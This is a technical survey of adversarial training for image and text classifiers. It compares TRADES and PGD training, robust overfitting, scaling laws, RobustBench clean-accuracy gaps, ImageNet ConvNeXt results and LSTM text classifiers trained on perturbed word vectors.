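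A wide network trained with TRADES at β = 6 had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6% against 20-step PGD. Mądry's network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 47.0% against the same attack, so TRADES seemed to have raised robust accuracy by almost ten points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

The advantage of TRADES is much smaller under matched conditions. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same wide ResNet with PGD training and with TRADES, kept the best version from each run and tested it with AutoAttack. PGD training reached a clean accuracy of 87.49% and a robust accuracy of 50.96%, and TRADES reached 85.35% and 51.88%. TRADES lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.9 points of robust accuracy compared with PGD training.

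### Robust overfitting

Much of the original gap between TRADES and PGD training came from when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the error on test images throughout training. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, robust error on test images against 10-step PGD dropped to 43.2%. It then climbed and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. It is rare in ordinary training, where networks usually keep improving on test images long after they fit the training images perfectly.

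The table gives accuracy in percent. The best epoch is the one with the highest accuracy against PGD on the test images.

| Training | Clean, best epoch | Clean, end | PGD, best epoch | PGD, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.1 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.1 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 49.4 |

Stopping PGD training at its best epoch lowered clean accuracy by half a point but raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points. At that epoch, PGD training beat TRADES on both measures. The public TRADES code stops one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, so the earlier comparison with Mądry's network probably favoured TRADES.

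Choosing the best epoch on the test set makes the reported result look slightly better than it should. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training an 18-layer ResNet. Its robust test error was 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points above the 46.7% at the best epoch on the test set.

Other common remedies for overfitting worked less well. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, cutout (which blanks out a square of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). Without early stopping, the same network's robust error with these remedies was between 48.8% and 55.2%. Smoother learning rate schedules made the robust error curve smoother but gave higher error at the best epoch. Wider networks also overfitted, but their best and final robust errors both fell as width increased.

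A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which appears only on images the network has not trained on.

### Unlabelled and generated images

The growing gap between training and test images suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for robust classification. Rice and colleagues tested this with a method that Yair Carmon and colleagues published in 2019. An ordinary classifier first labels 500,000 unlabelled photographs, and adversarial training then uses these photographs alongside the original images. With early stopping, this lowered the 18-layer ResNet's robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%, and it was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping alone. Without early stopping, the error varied widely from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1%.

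Images without reliable labels can help in TRADES training because the second term of the loss compares two outputs of the same network without using the label. Any realistic image can therefore be used to train the network to keep its output steady under perturbations within the budget. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that averaging this term over more unlabelled images gives a better estimate of its true value.

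Generative models can supply such images in almost any number. Sven Gowal and colleagues trained robust classifiers on generated images in 2021, as did Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 50 million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The resulting network had 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to an older RobustBench table that Carlini copied into a test question for language models in *Initial Query*. A redesigned network trained on the same number of generated images reached 93.27% and 71.07%.

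The 2023 network was almost 20 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the PGD-trained wide ResNet of Wang and colleagues, and nearly 6 points more accurate on clean images. Part of this gain came from the network's much larger size rather than from the extra images. Training a larger network on more images can raise both accuracies at once, which no choice of β did in Zhang's experiments.

### How far scaling can go

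In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, to measure the robustness gains from larger networks and more images. They used the TRADES loss with β = 5 and a 10-step PGD attack. The training sets held between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and with rare exceptions they used each image only once per network.

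They varied the quality of the images as well, using seven versions of their generators. They measured quality with the FID score, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. For images of perfect quality, their formula for the test loss has the form

L = A/Nᵖ + B/Dʳ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, p, r and E are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset, which was 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76. When extended to cover image quality, the formula also accurately predicted the loss for two generators not used in the fit.

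Training takes roughly 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network means fewer images. With good images, Bartoldson and colleagues found it best to increase both at about the same rate, so four times the computation should go toward training a network about twice as large on about twice as many images. With poor images, extra images add less, so more of the computation should go to the network.

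By this standard, the 2023 network was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.11% on clean images. The largest run trained a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers, with 16 times the basic number of filters) on 500 million samples, equal to 10,000 epochs on the original dataset. It took more than 10²¹ operations and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was three points higher than in 2023, but clean accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

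The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. The 90% figure is rough because the prediction extends the fitted curve about a billion times beyond the largest run, and their different formulas give different estimates of E. It also applies only to one family of networks and one way of training them.

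#### The test on people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling exists because some attacked images no longer show what their labels describe. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. The team members averaged about 64% accuracy, 25% lower than on the clean versions of the same images.

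On the generous assumption that people also recognised every attacked image the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The attack aimed to fool the network, so this figure does not show how accurate people would be against an attack designed to fool them.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid images, most participants made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The invalid images account for just over a quarter of its errors, and the network still failed on 1,902 images that people could recognise.

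### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, improved the WideResNet-94-16 without training it again. They added a filter before every activation function in the network. For each channel, meaning the map that one convolutional filter produces, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values over the training images. The new filter then changes a value a as follows:

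a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and stays the same otherwise

With a mean of 0.2 and a threshold α · σ of 0.1, every value from 0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0.2, while 0.35 stays unchanged. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit them. They used one α for the whole network and chose the value that gave the most robustness without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy.

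Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, then the highest score on RobustBench, while clean accuracy was nearly unchanged. Some of this gain may come from gradient masking. The filter's gradient is zero around the mean, which hinders training, so Amini and colleagues added the filter only afterwards. The zero gradient hinders gradient-based attacks in the same way. AutoAttack partly guards against overestimating robustness for this reason, because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

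The table follows the benchmark from 2017 to 2024, with accuracy in percent.

| Network | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's wide ResNet | none | 87.3 | 44.04 |
| PGD training, best epoch (Wang and colleagues) | none | 87.49 | 50.96 |
| TRADES, best epoch (Wang and colleagues) | none | 85.35 | 51.88 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |
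| The same network with MeanSparse | 300 million generated | nearly unchanged | 75.28 |

### Recent attempts to ease the conflict

Other researchers have tried to raise both clean and robust accuracy on small networks without extra images. Their reported gains depend heavily on the attack used for testing.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured the cosine between the weight gradients of the clean loss and the adversarial loss, which can point in different directions. If the cosine is above a chosen limit, such as 0.8, their method updates the weights with the clean gradient alone. Otherwise, it adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the cosine between the sum and the clean gradient up to that limit. With a limit of 0.8 and two gradients of equal length at right angles, this means adding 1.33 times the clean gradient.

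On an 18-layer ResNet, clean accuracy rose from 82.39% with equal weighting of the two losses to 86.59%, and accuracy against PGD at 8/255 rose from 47.03% to 74.42%. The second gain is hard to believe because it would make a small network trained on 50,000 images as robust as the best large ones, even though the method always keeps the update close to the clean gradient.

Accuracy against PGD also remained at 70.33% at a budget of 32/255, where the PGD-trained network of Shaeiri and colleagues had fallen to 1%. Against AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, accuracy at 8/255 was 63.01%, eleven points lower than against ordinary PGD. These are typical signs of gradient masking, but the detailed CIFAR-10 results include no AutoAttack score to check this.

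Wang and colleagues first looked at images so close to the decision boundary that an attack can push them across it with a tenth of the usual budget. Using smaller perturbations on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy, but doing the same on the other images badly reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary.

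RAAT, a method from Wang and colleagues, also adds a term to the loss. The training program makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it differently, attacks both and blends the results. The term penalizes the network when its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two copies before the attack. Compared with PGD training on an 18-layer ResNet, RAAT raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2 points, averaged over three runs. On a wide ResNet, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points and left clean accuracy the same. These gains are small but more credible because they hold under AutoAttack.

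Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built TCN, a network that takes the perturbation budget as a second input. A small added network converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel, so the same weights can behave differently at different budgets. Training uses budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with clean images appearing more often than the rest.

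With an 18-layer ResNet, TCN reached 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. A version that saw clean images less often during training scored 92.77% and 44.85%. But to get these scores, the network must be given the attack budget in advance. When the budget input was 8/255 for every image, clean accuracy was 87.44%. When it was 0, accuracy against PGD at 8/255 dropped to 11.68%. In practice, users would not know whether someone had altered an image, so they could not get the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy together.

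The table compares the three methods with the baselines from the same papers, all on 18-layer ResNets at 8/255. The scores are percentages, and the PGD attacks differ between papers.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and PGD losses, equal weights (Xue and colleagues) | 82.4 | 47.0 | not given |
| Conflict-aware training | 86.6 | 74.4 | not given |
| PGD training (Wang and colleagues) | 82.9 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
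| RAAT | 83.7 | 54.6 | 47.9 |
| PGD training (Hou and Liu) | 84.1 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| TCN with budget input 8/255 | 87.4 | 45.2 | 25.3 |

Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or beats ordinary adversarial training under every attack, but in their AutoAttack results at 8/255 it was six points behind PGD training on the small network and 13 points behind on a wide ResNet. Their PGD-trained baseline is also weak, scoring 15 points below that of Wang and colleagues under AutoAttack, although both are 18-layer ResNets. At 8/255, TCN's higher clean accuracy therefore came with a loss of robustness that did not show up under 20-step PGD.

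## Clean accuracy lost by 186 robust image classifiers

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the clean accuracy the same network would have had with ordinary training. A reader who sees that a robust network has 84% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't tell whether the loss is 2 points or 10. Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares clean accuracy under robust and ordinary training for 186 entries from four tracks of the RobustBench leaderboard.

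### How the comparison works

The accuracy gap of a robust network with clean accuracy a is

Δ = a − r

where r is a reference accuracy from ordinary training. A negative gap means that the robust network does worse on unaltered images. Bunzel uses several references. The best and median scores come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. The same-year reference is the best score published up to the year in which the robust network appeared. For the matched reference, Bunzel looked up by hand the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture.

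The measured loss depends heavily on the choice of r. RobustBench lists Mądry's wide ResNet at 87.14% on clean CIFAR-10 images. That is 12.4 points below the best score of any year (99.50%) but only 6.4 points below the best score as of 2018 (93.57%). Mądry and colleagues measured a loss of 7.9 points against the same network with ordinary training. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the others also reflect better architectures and larger training sets.

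### Gaps on the four tracks

The table gives mean gaps in percentage points. The last column covers only the networks for which Bunzel found the accuracy of the exact architecture, and gives their number in brackets.

| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
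| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

The same-year gaps are within 0.12 points of the gaps to the best score, because ordinary networks were close to their current records early on. The best CIFAR-10 score was already 99.37% in 2019.

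The L2 track has the smallest loss, probably because its perturbation budget is much smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. CIFAR-100 has the largest loss. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 images per class.

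Bunzel also looked separately at the ten most robust networks on each track.

| Track | Mean clean accuracy of the top ten | Gap to best | Gap to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 |

On three of the four tracks, the most robust networks are also considerably more accurate on clean images than the average robust network. This fits the CIFAR-10 results above, where larger networks and more images raised both accuracies. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those from 2024, while the best clean accuracy of an ordinary network rose by less than one percentage point. The gap remains, and Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) call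 the trade-off persistent in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*.

### Errors in the matched baselines

The matched comparison covers 184 networks. For 94 of them, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one. The most important substitution is for WideResNet-70-16, the architecture of many of the most robust networks. Its baseline is the 95.34% accuracy of WideResNet-40-8, a much smaller network. This is lower than the 96.0% baseline for WideResNet-28-10, so it probably understates the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

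On CIFAR-100 the same stand-in makes the loss look far too large. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a reported gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WideResNet-40-8. The largest matched gap on the track, 34.48 points, implies the same baseline. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks are a WideResNet-70-16 or contain one. If their baseline were the 80.75% that WideResNet-28-10 reaches on CIFAR-100, the track's mean gap would shrink from 17.47 to about 14.0 points. The exact matches give almost the same figure, so 14 points is the better estimate.

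Even when the architectures match exactly, the measured loss depends on which ordinarily trained network is the baseline. Croce and colleagues list an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.2 points below Bunzel's baseline for that architecture. Still, the average matched loss of about 8 points for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agrees well with controlled experiments such as Mądry's.

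Some chart captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict the tables. One gives an ImageNet reference of 93.58%, although the best ImageNet score in the tables is 91.00%.

### Networks that seem to beat their baselines

Bunzel reports only two robust networks with higher clean accuracy than their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on the L2 track and the other by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that adversarial training can be done without losing clean accuracy.

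The ImageNet case is an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that Croce and colleagues list at the bottom of their ImageNet table for comparison, with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Bunzel's baseline for a ResNet-50 is 76.13%, exactly 0.39 points lower. The track's mean clean accuracy also equals 73.12% only if this network is one of the 30. Without it, the mean matched gap on ImageNet grows from 8.52 to about 8.8 points.

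The L2 case is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images, which reached 95.74% against the 95.34% stand-in baseline from the smaller network. Two other networks of this architecture also beat the stand-in, by 0.20 and 0.17 points, so the count of two is wrong as well. Among the L2 networks with an exactly matching baseline, every robust network falls short of it by at least 0.84 points.

### Extra images, hybrids and networks that are not robust

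Many robust networks were trained on far more images than their baselines. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks on the L-infinity track carry RobustBench's label for extra data, but the label doesn't cover generated images. In the older table that Carlini copied, the 2023 network trained on 50 million generated images is listed as having no extra data. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 used as the baseline in many of the comparisons was trained on the standard 50,000 images. It would probably do better with millions more, so the matched gaps understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy when both networks get the same data.

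The reference scores have a similar problem. Bunzel also computed them without models that used extra data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.00%. That score belongs to CoCa, which was pretrained on very large sets of images and captions, so the filter evidently did not remove CoCa.

Generated images may also make the robust networks look better than they are. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, found that large generated datasets resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do. Training on only the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set could give robustness comparable to training on all of them. They conclude that the benchmark may overstate how robust these networks are on new images. The similarity also seems likely to raise clean accuracy, in which case the measured gaps are too small.

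Hybrid models, which combine the outputs of a robust network and an accurate network that is not robust, shift the averages in the same direction. One hybrid, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier hybrid, with 95.23% clean accuracy, has the smallest matched gap on the L-infinity CIFAR-10 track, 0.11 points. On ImageNet, the smallest gap to the median ordinary score is 1.02 points. Bunzel attributes it to a 2023 ConvNeXt, but that model reached 75.90%, so the gap fits only MixedNUTS, at 81.48%.

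Three of the ten most robust CIFAR-100 entries are hybrids too. The other seven have a mean clean accuracy of 71.5%, which is 24.6 points below the best ordinary score, compared with 21.2 points for all ten.

Four CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% have almost no robustness, scoring 1.35% or less under AutoAttack. One of them, a ResNet-18, has the smallest gap among the exact matches on that track, at 2.18 points. Another entry, a small five-layer network, has only 44.73% clean accuracy because its designers trained it so that they could prove its robustness mathematically. These entries are too few to change the mean gap by more than about half a point, but they make the reported ranges misleading.

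The robust accuracies also need care, because Bunzel uses AutoAttack scores, whereas Croce and colleagues list the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. This matters for MeanSparse, a filter that seemed to raise the best CIFAR-10 score from 73.71% to 75.28%. Croce and colleagues list that network at 73.10%, slightly below the version without the filter. The same is true of all six MeanSparse networks in their tables. Amini and colleagues tested their filter with an attack designed against it and still found a clear gain, but only on an 18-layer ResNet. The lower scores presumably come from stronger attacks, and they suggest that MeanSparse mostly masked gradients.

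*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* reports that simple detectors catch nearly all AutoAttack images at 8/255, which is an argument that this budget is unrealistic. If a smaller budget is enough in practice, the loss of clean accuracy should also be smaller, as the L2 track suggests. But an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it, so easy detection doesn't settle which budget a network should withstand.

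### Convolutional networks on ImageNet

Later ImageNet experiments often use ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with several design choices taken from attention-based transformers. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained both ConvNeXts and transformers with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and two steps of AutoPGD.

Much of their improvement came from the training recipe. A small ConvNeXt trained from random weights for 50 epochs reached 64.0% clean accuracy and 37.1% under AutoAttack. Starting from the weights of a normally trained network raised these to 69.4% and 41.6%. Adding heavy data augmentation, which distorts and blends the training images, raised them to 71.0% and 46.5%, and extending training to 300 epochs raised them to 72.4% and 48.6%. Heavy augmentation had failed when training started from random weights.

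Singh and colleagues also replaced the first layer of ConvNeXt, which cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 patches, with two small overlapping convolutions, which they call ConvStem. This raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks by only about one point, but accuracy under L2 attacks, which were not used in training, rose from 38.0% to 48.4%.

The table gives the strongest ImageNet results and Wong's FGSM-trained ResNet-50. Accuracy is in percent. Entries without an author come from the tables of Croce and colleagues. The newest networks in those tables date from 2024.

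| Network | Type | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, FGSM training (Wong and colleagues) | convolutional | 55.62 | 26.24 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem (Singh and colleagues) | convolutional | 72.72 | 49.46 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem (Singh and colleagues) | convolutional | 75.90 | 56.14 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem (Singh and colleagues) | convolutional | 77.00 | 57.70 |
| ConvNeXt-L, 2023 | convolutional | 78.02 | 58.48 |
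| ViT-B with ConvStem (Singh and colleagues) | transformer | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| Swin-L, 2023 | transformer | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| Swin-L, trained with the MIMIR method | transformer | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| MixedNUTS, 2024 | hybrid of both | 81.48 | 58.50 |

The best convolutional network is about one point behind the best transformers on both measures. Architecture therefore matters much less among the top models in the table than it did when researchers compared ResNets with newer networks.

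Singh and colleagues also measured the loss of clean accuracy in a better-controlled way. They trained seven networks of different sizes, four convolutional and three transformers, first normally and then adversarially, and tested both versions of each on the same 5,000 images. Mean clean accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.4%, a loss of 7.6 points, even though the adversarial training started from the normally trained weights and lasted up to 300 epochs.

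Stronger attacks during training lowered clean accuracy slightly. After 50 epochs, the small ConvNeXt with ConvStem had 71.0% clean and 46.4% robust accuracy with one-step training, and 69.1% and 47.5% with two-step training. A larger perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy more. Singh and colleagues trained the ConvNeXt-B for 50 epochs at 4/255, which gave it 75.3% clean accuracy, and then for 25 more at 8/255. Its clean accuracy fell to 71.7%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 33.2%.

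Testing the ConvNeXt-B on images of 256 × 256 pixels, rather than the 224 × 224 used in training, raised its clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9% and its robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. The gain in robust accuracy is surprising, since more pixels give an attacker more values to change. At 8/255 the benefit was smaller, and at 320 × 320 robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower than at the training size.

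## LSTM text classifiers trained on perturbed word vectors

Adversarial training almost always makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. But Miyato and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on slightly altered word vectors made fewer mistakes on unaltered reviews, news articles and encyclopedia pages than the same LSTMs with ordinary training. They proposed the method as regularisation, not as a defence, and later tests found that it offers little protection when an attacker replaces words with synonyms.

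### Moving a word vector

Words cannot change by a tiny amount, so the method perturbs their vectors, which hold 256 or 512 numbers each. To stop training from escaping the perturbation by lengthening the vectors, Miyato and colleagues replace each word vector vₖ with

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance of the word vectors, weighted by how often each word occurs in the training texts. Normalisation alone did not improve accuracy. The ordinary LSTM's error on IMDB, a set of film reviews, was 7.39% with normalised vectors and 7.33% without.

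The perturbation is the gradient of the loss, rescaled to length ε. Suppose the gradient has three entries, 0.3, −0.4 and 1.2. Its length is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3, so with ε = 2.6 the perturbation is twice the gradient, (0.6, −0.8, 2.4). An FGSM step of the same length would be about (1.5, −1.5, 1.5). The rise in the loss is approximately the sum of each change times its gradient entry, which is 3.38 for the rescaled gradient and 2.85 for FGSM. In this approximation, no change of that length raises the loss by more than 3.38.

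On IMDB, ε = 5 worked very well. An average review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, for a total of 61,184. After normalisation, the vector of these numbers typically has a Euclidean length of √61,184, or about 247, so the perturbation is about 2% as long as the input.

Even if the whole perturbation fell on one word, it would rarely turn that word into another. A typical normalised word vector has a length of √256 = 16. In the ordinary LSTM, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" (one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors) was 0.361. Two vectors of length 16 with that cosine distance are 16 · √(2 · 0.361), or about 13.6, apart.

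### Virtual adversarial training

The adversarial loss needs the correct label. Virtual adversarial training replaces the label with the network's own output on the clean text, and penalises changes in that output. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the network gives a review a 90% probability of being positive and a 10% probability of being negative, and a perturbation changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.5) + 0.1 · log(0.25), or about 0.23. It is zero when the two outputs are the same.

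The later TRADES loss for images has a similar penalty. In both methods, the attack has to start from a slightly shifted input. The text method shifts the word vectors by a tiny random amount, computes the gradient of the divergence there, and rescales that gradient to length ε. Both methods can also train on unlabelled data.

### Error on unaltered text

Miyato and colleagues first trained an LSTM with 1,024 units to predict the next word in both labelled and unlabelled texts, then trained it to classify the labelled ones. The ordinary LSTM had the same pretraining and also used dropout on its word vectors. For each method, they chose the dropout rate and, where it applied, ε on held-out validation texts.

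Elec contains reviews of electronic products, RCV1 contains news articles in 55 topics, DBpedia contains Wikipedia pages in 14 categories, and Rotten Tomatoes contains snippets of film reviews. The table gives the percent error on clean test texts.

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Unlabelled texts | Ordinary | Adversarial | Virtual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
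| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not given |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |

Adversarial training lowered the error on all five datasets. On IMDB it corrected 295 mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews, about one in six of those the ordinary LSTM made. On RCV1 it corrected only one mistake in 26.

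Random noise of a similar size helped much less than adversarial training. On IMDB, it lowered the error from 7.39% to 7.20% when applied to the labelled reviews. On DBpedia, it lowered the error from 0.90% to 0.85%, about half the gain from adversarial training.

Virtual adversarial training did better than adversarial training on four of the five datasets, but on three of those four it also trained on unlabelled texts. Adding noise to both labelled and unlabelled IMDB reviews, with the same penalty on changed outputs, lowered the error by 0.61 points to 6.78%. Virtual adversarial training lowered it by 1.48 points, so a good part of its advantage probably came from the extra reviews.

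On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training alone gave worse results than ordinary training. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled reviews overwhelmed the loss on labelled ones because the labelled snippets are few and short. Each update used 64 texts for the ordinary loss and 512 for the virtual adversarial loss.

Adversarial training also changed which word vectors were close together. The language model had placed "good" and "bad" near each other, since both can describe the same nouns. "Bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" after ordinary training but only the 19th-nearest after adversarial training. The adversarial loss is high when a small change turns a positive review into a negative one, so training pushes words like "good" and "bad" apart.

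### Repeating the experiment

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, reimplemented both methods. They also tested a version that moves each word vector only towards the vectors of existing words. For every word in a text, it finds the ten nearest words in the vocabulary, computes the direction to each, and uses one gradient to determine how far to move along each direction. The table gives the error on clean test texts in percent.

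| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Virtual | Adversarial, towards real words | Virtual, towards real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05 | 6.12 | 5.69 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Elec | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.66 | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| RCV1 | 12.01 | 10.93 | 11.80 | 10.07 | 11.68 |
| DBpedia | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.26 | 14.24 | 14.12 |

Adversarial training again reduced errors on all five datasets, although on DBpedia it classified only about 14 more of the 70,000 pages correctly. Sato and colleagues had much higher errors on RCV1 than Miyato and colleagues because they lacked the computing resources for a large pretrained language model. Virtual adversarial training, which had earlier done poorly on Rotten Tomatoes, lowered the error there by 3.1 points, so the earlier failure probably depended on details of the training.

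Because the perturbations pointed towards real words, they could be read as word replacements. In one positive review, the strongest perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse". That replacement would change the correct label, so a classifier should not always ignore a perturbation towards a real word. Sato and colleagues also built texts that fooled the trained LSTM, such as a negative review that it classified as positive after they replaced "this" with "that". They give only individual examples and do not report the LSTM's accuracy under such an attack.

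Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, tested the losses on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text forwards and backwards, without language-model pretraining. With labelled IMDB reviews only, the error was 6.43% after ordinary training, 5.96% after adversarial training and 5.98% after virtual adversarial training, so the two adversarial methods did almost equally well on the same data. Adding unlabelled reviews lowered the virtual method's error to 5.52%, which supports the view that its advantage comes mainly from the extra texts.

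Sachan and colleagues also left out the normalisation of word vectors, because it had lowered accuracy in their first experiments. They chose ε separately for each dataset, and the gain remained. Their lowest error, 4.32%, came from combining both adversarial losses with a term that favours confident predictions. The unlabelled data included the test reviews, so the error might be slightly higher on entirely new reviews. This combined training took about 15 hours (45 epochs of 20 minutes each), compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training.

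### Tagging words and extracting relations

The method also helps when a network must label every word in a sentence. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev, 2017) applies it to a bidirectional LSTM that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The training perturbs both word and letter vectors, and weights the clean and adversarial losses equally. Because sentences vary in length, ε is set to α√D, where D is the number of values in the input and α is 0.01 or 0.05. After normalisation, this makes the perturbation 1% or 5% as long as a typical input, compared with the 2% calculated above for IMDB.

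Adversarial training raised tagging accuracy on English newspaper text only from 97.54% to 97.58%, or about 50 more correctly tagged words in a test set of roughly 130,000. Accuracy improved in all 27 languages tested, by an average of about 0.25 points. The gain averaged 0.35 points for languages with fewer than 60,000 words of training text and 0.20 points for the rest. For Romanian, one of the smaller datasets, the ordinary tagger began to overfit after 1,000 training steps, while the adversarially trained one kept improving until 2,500.

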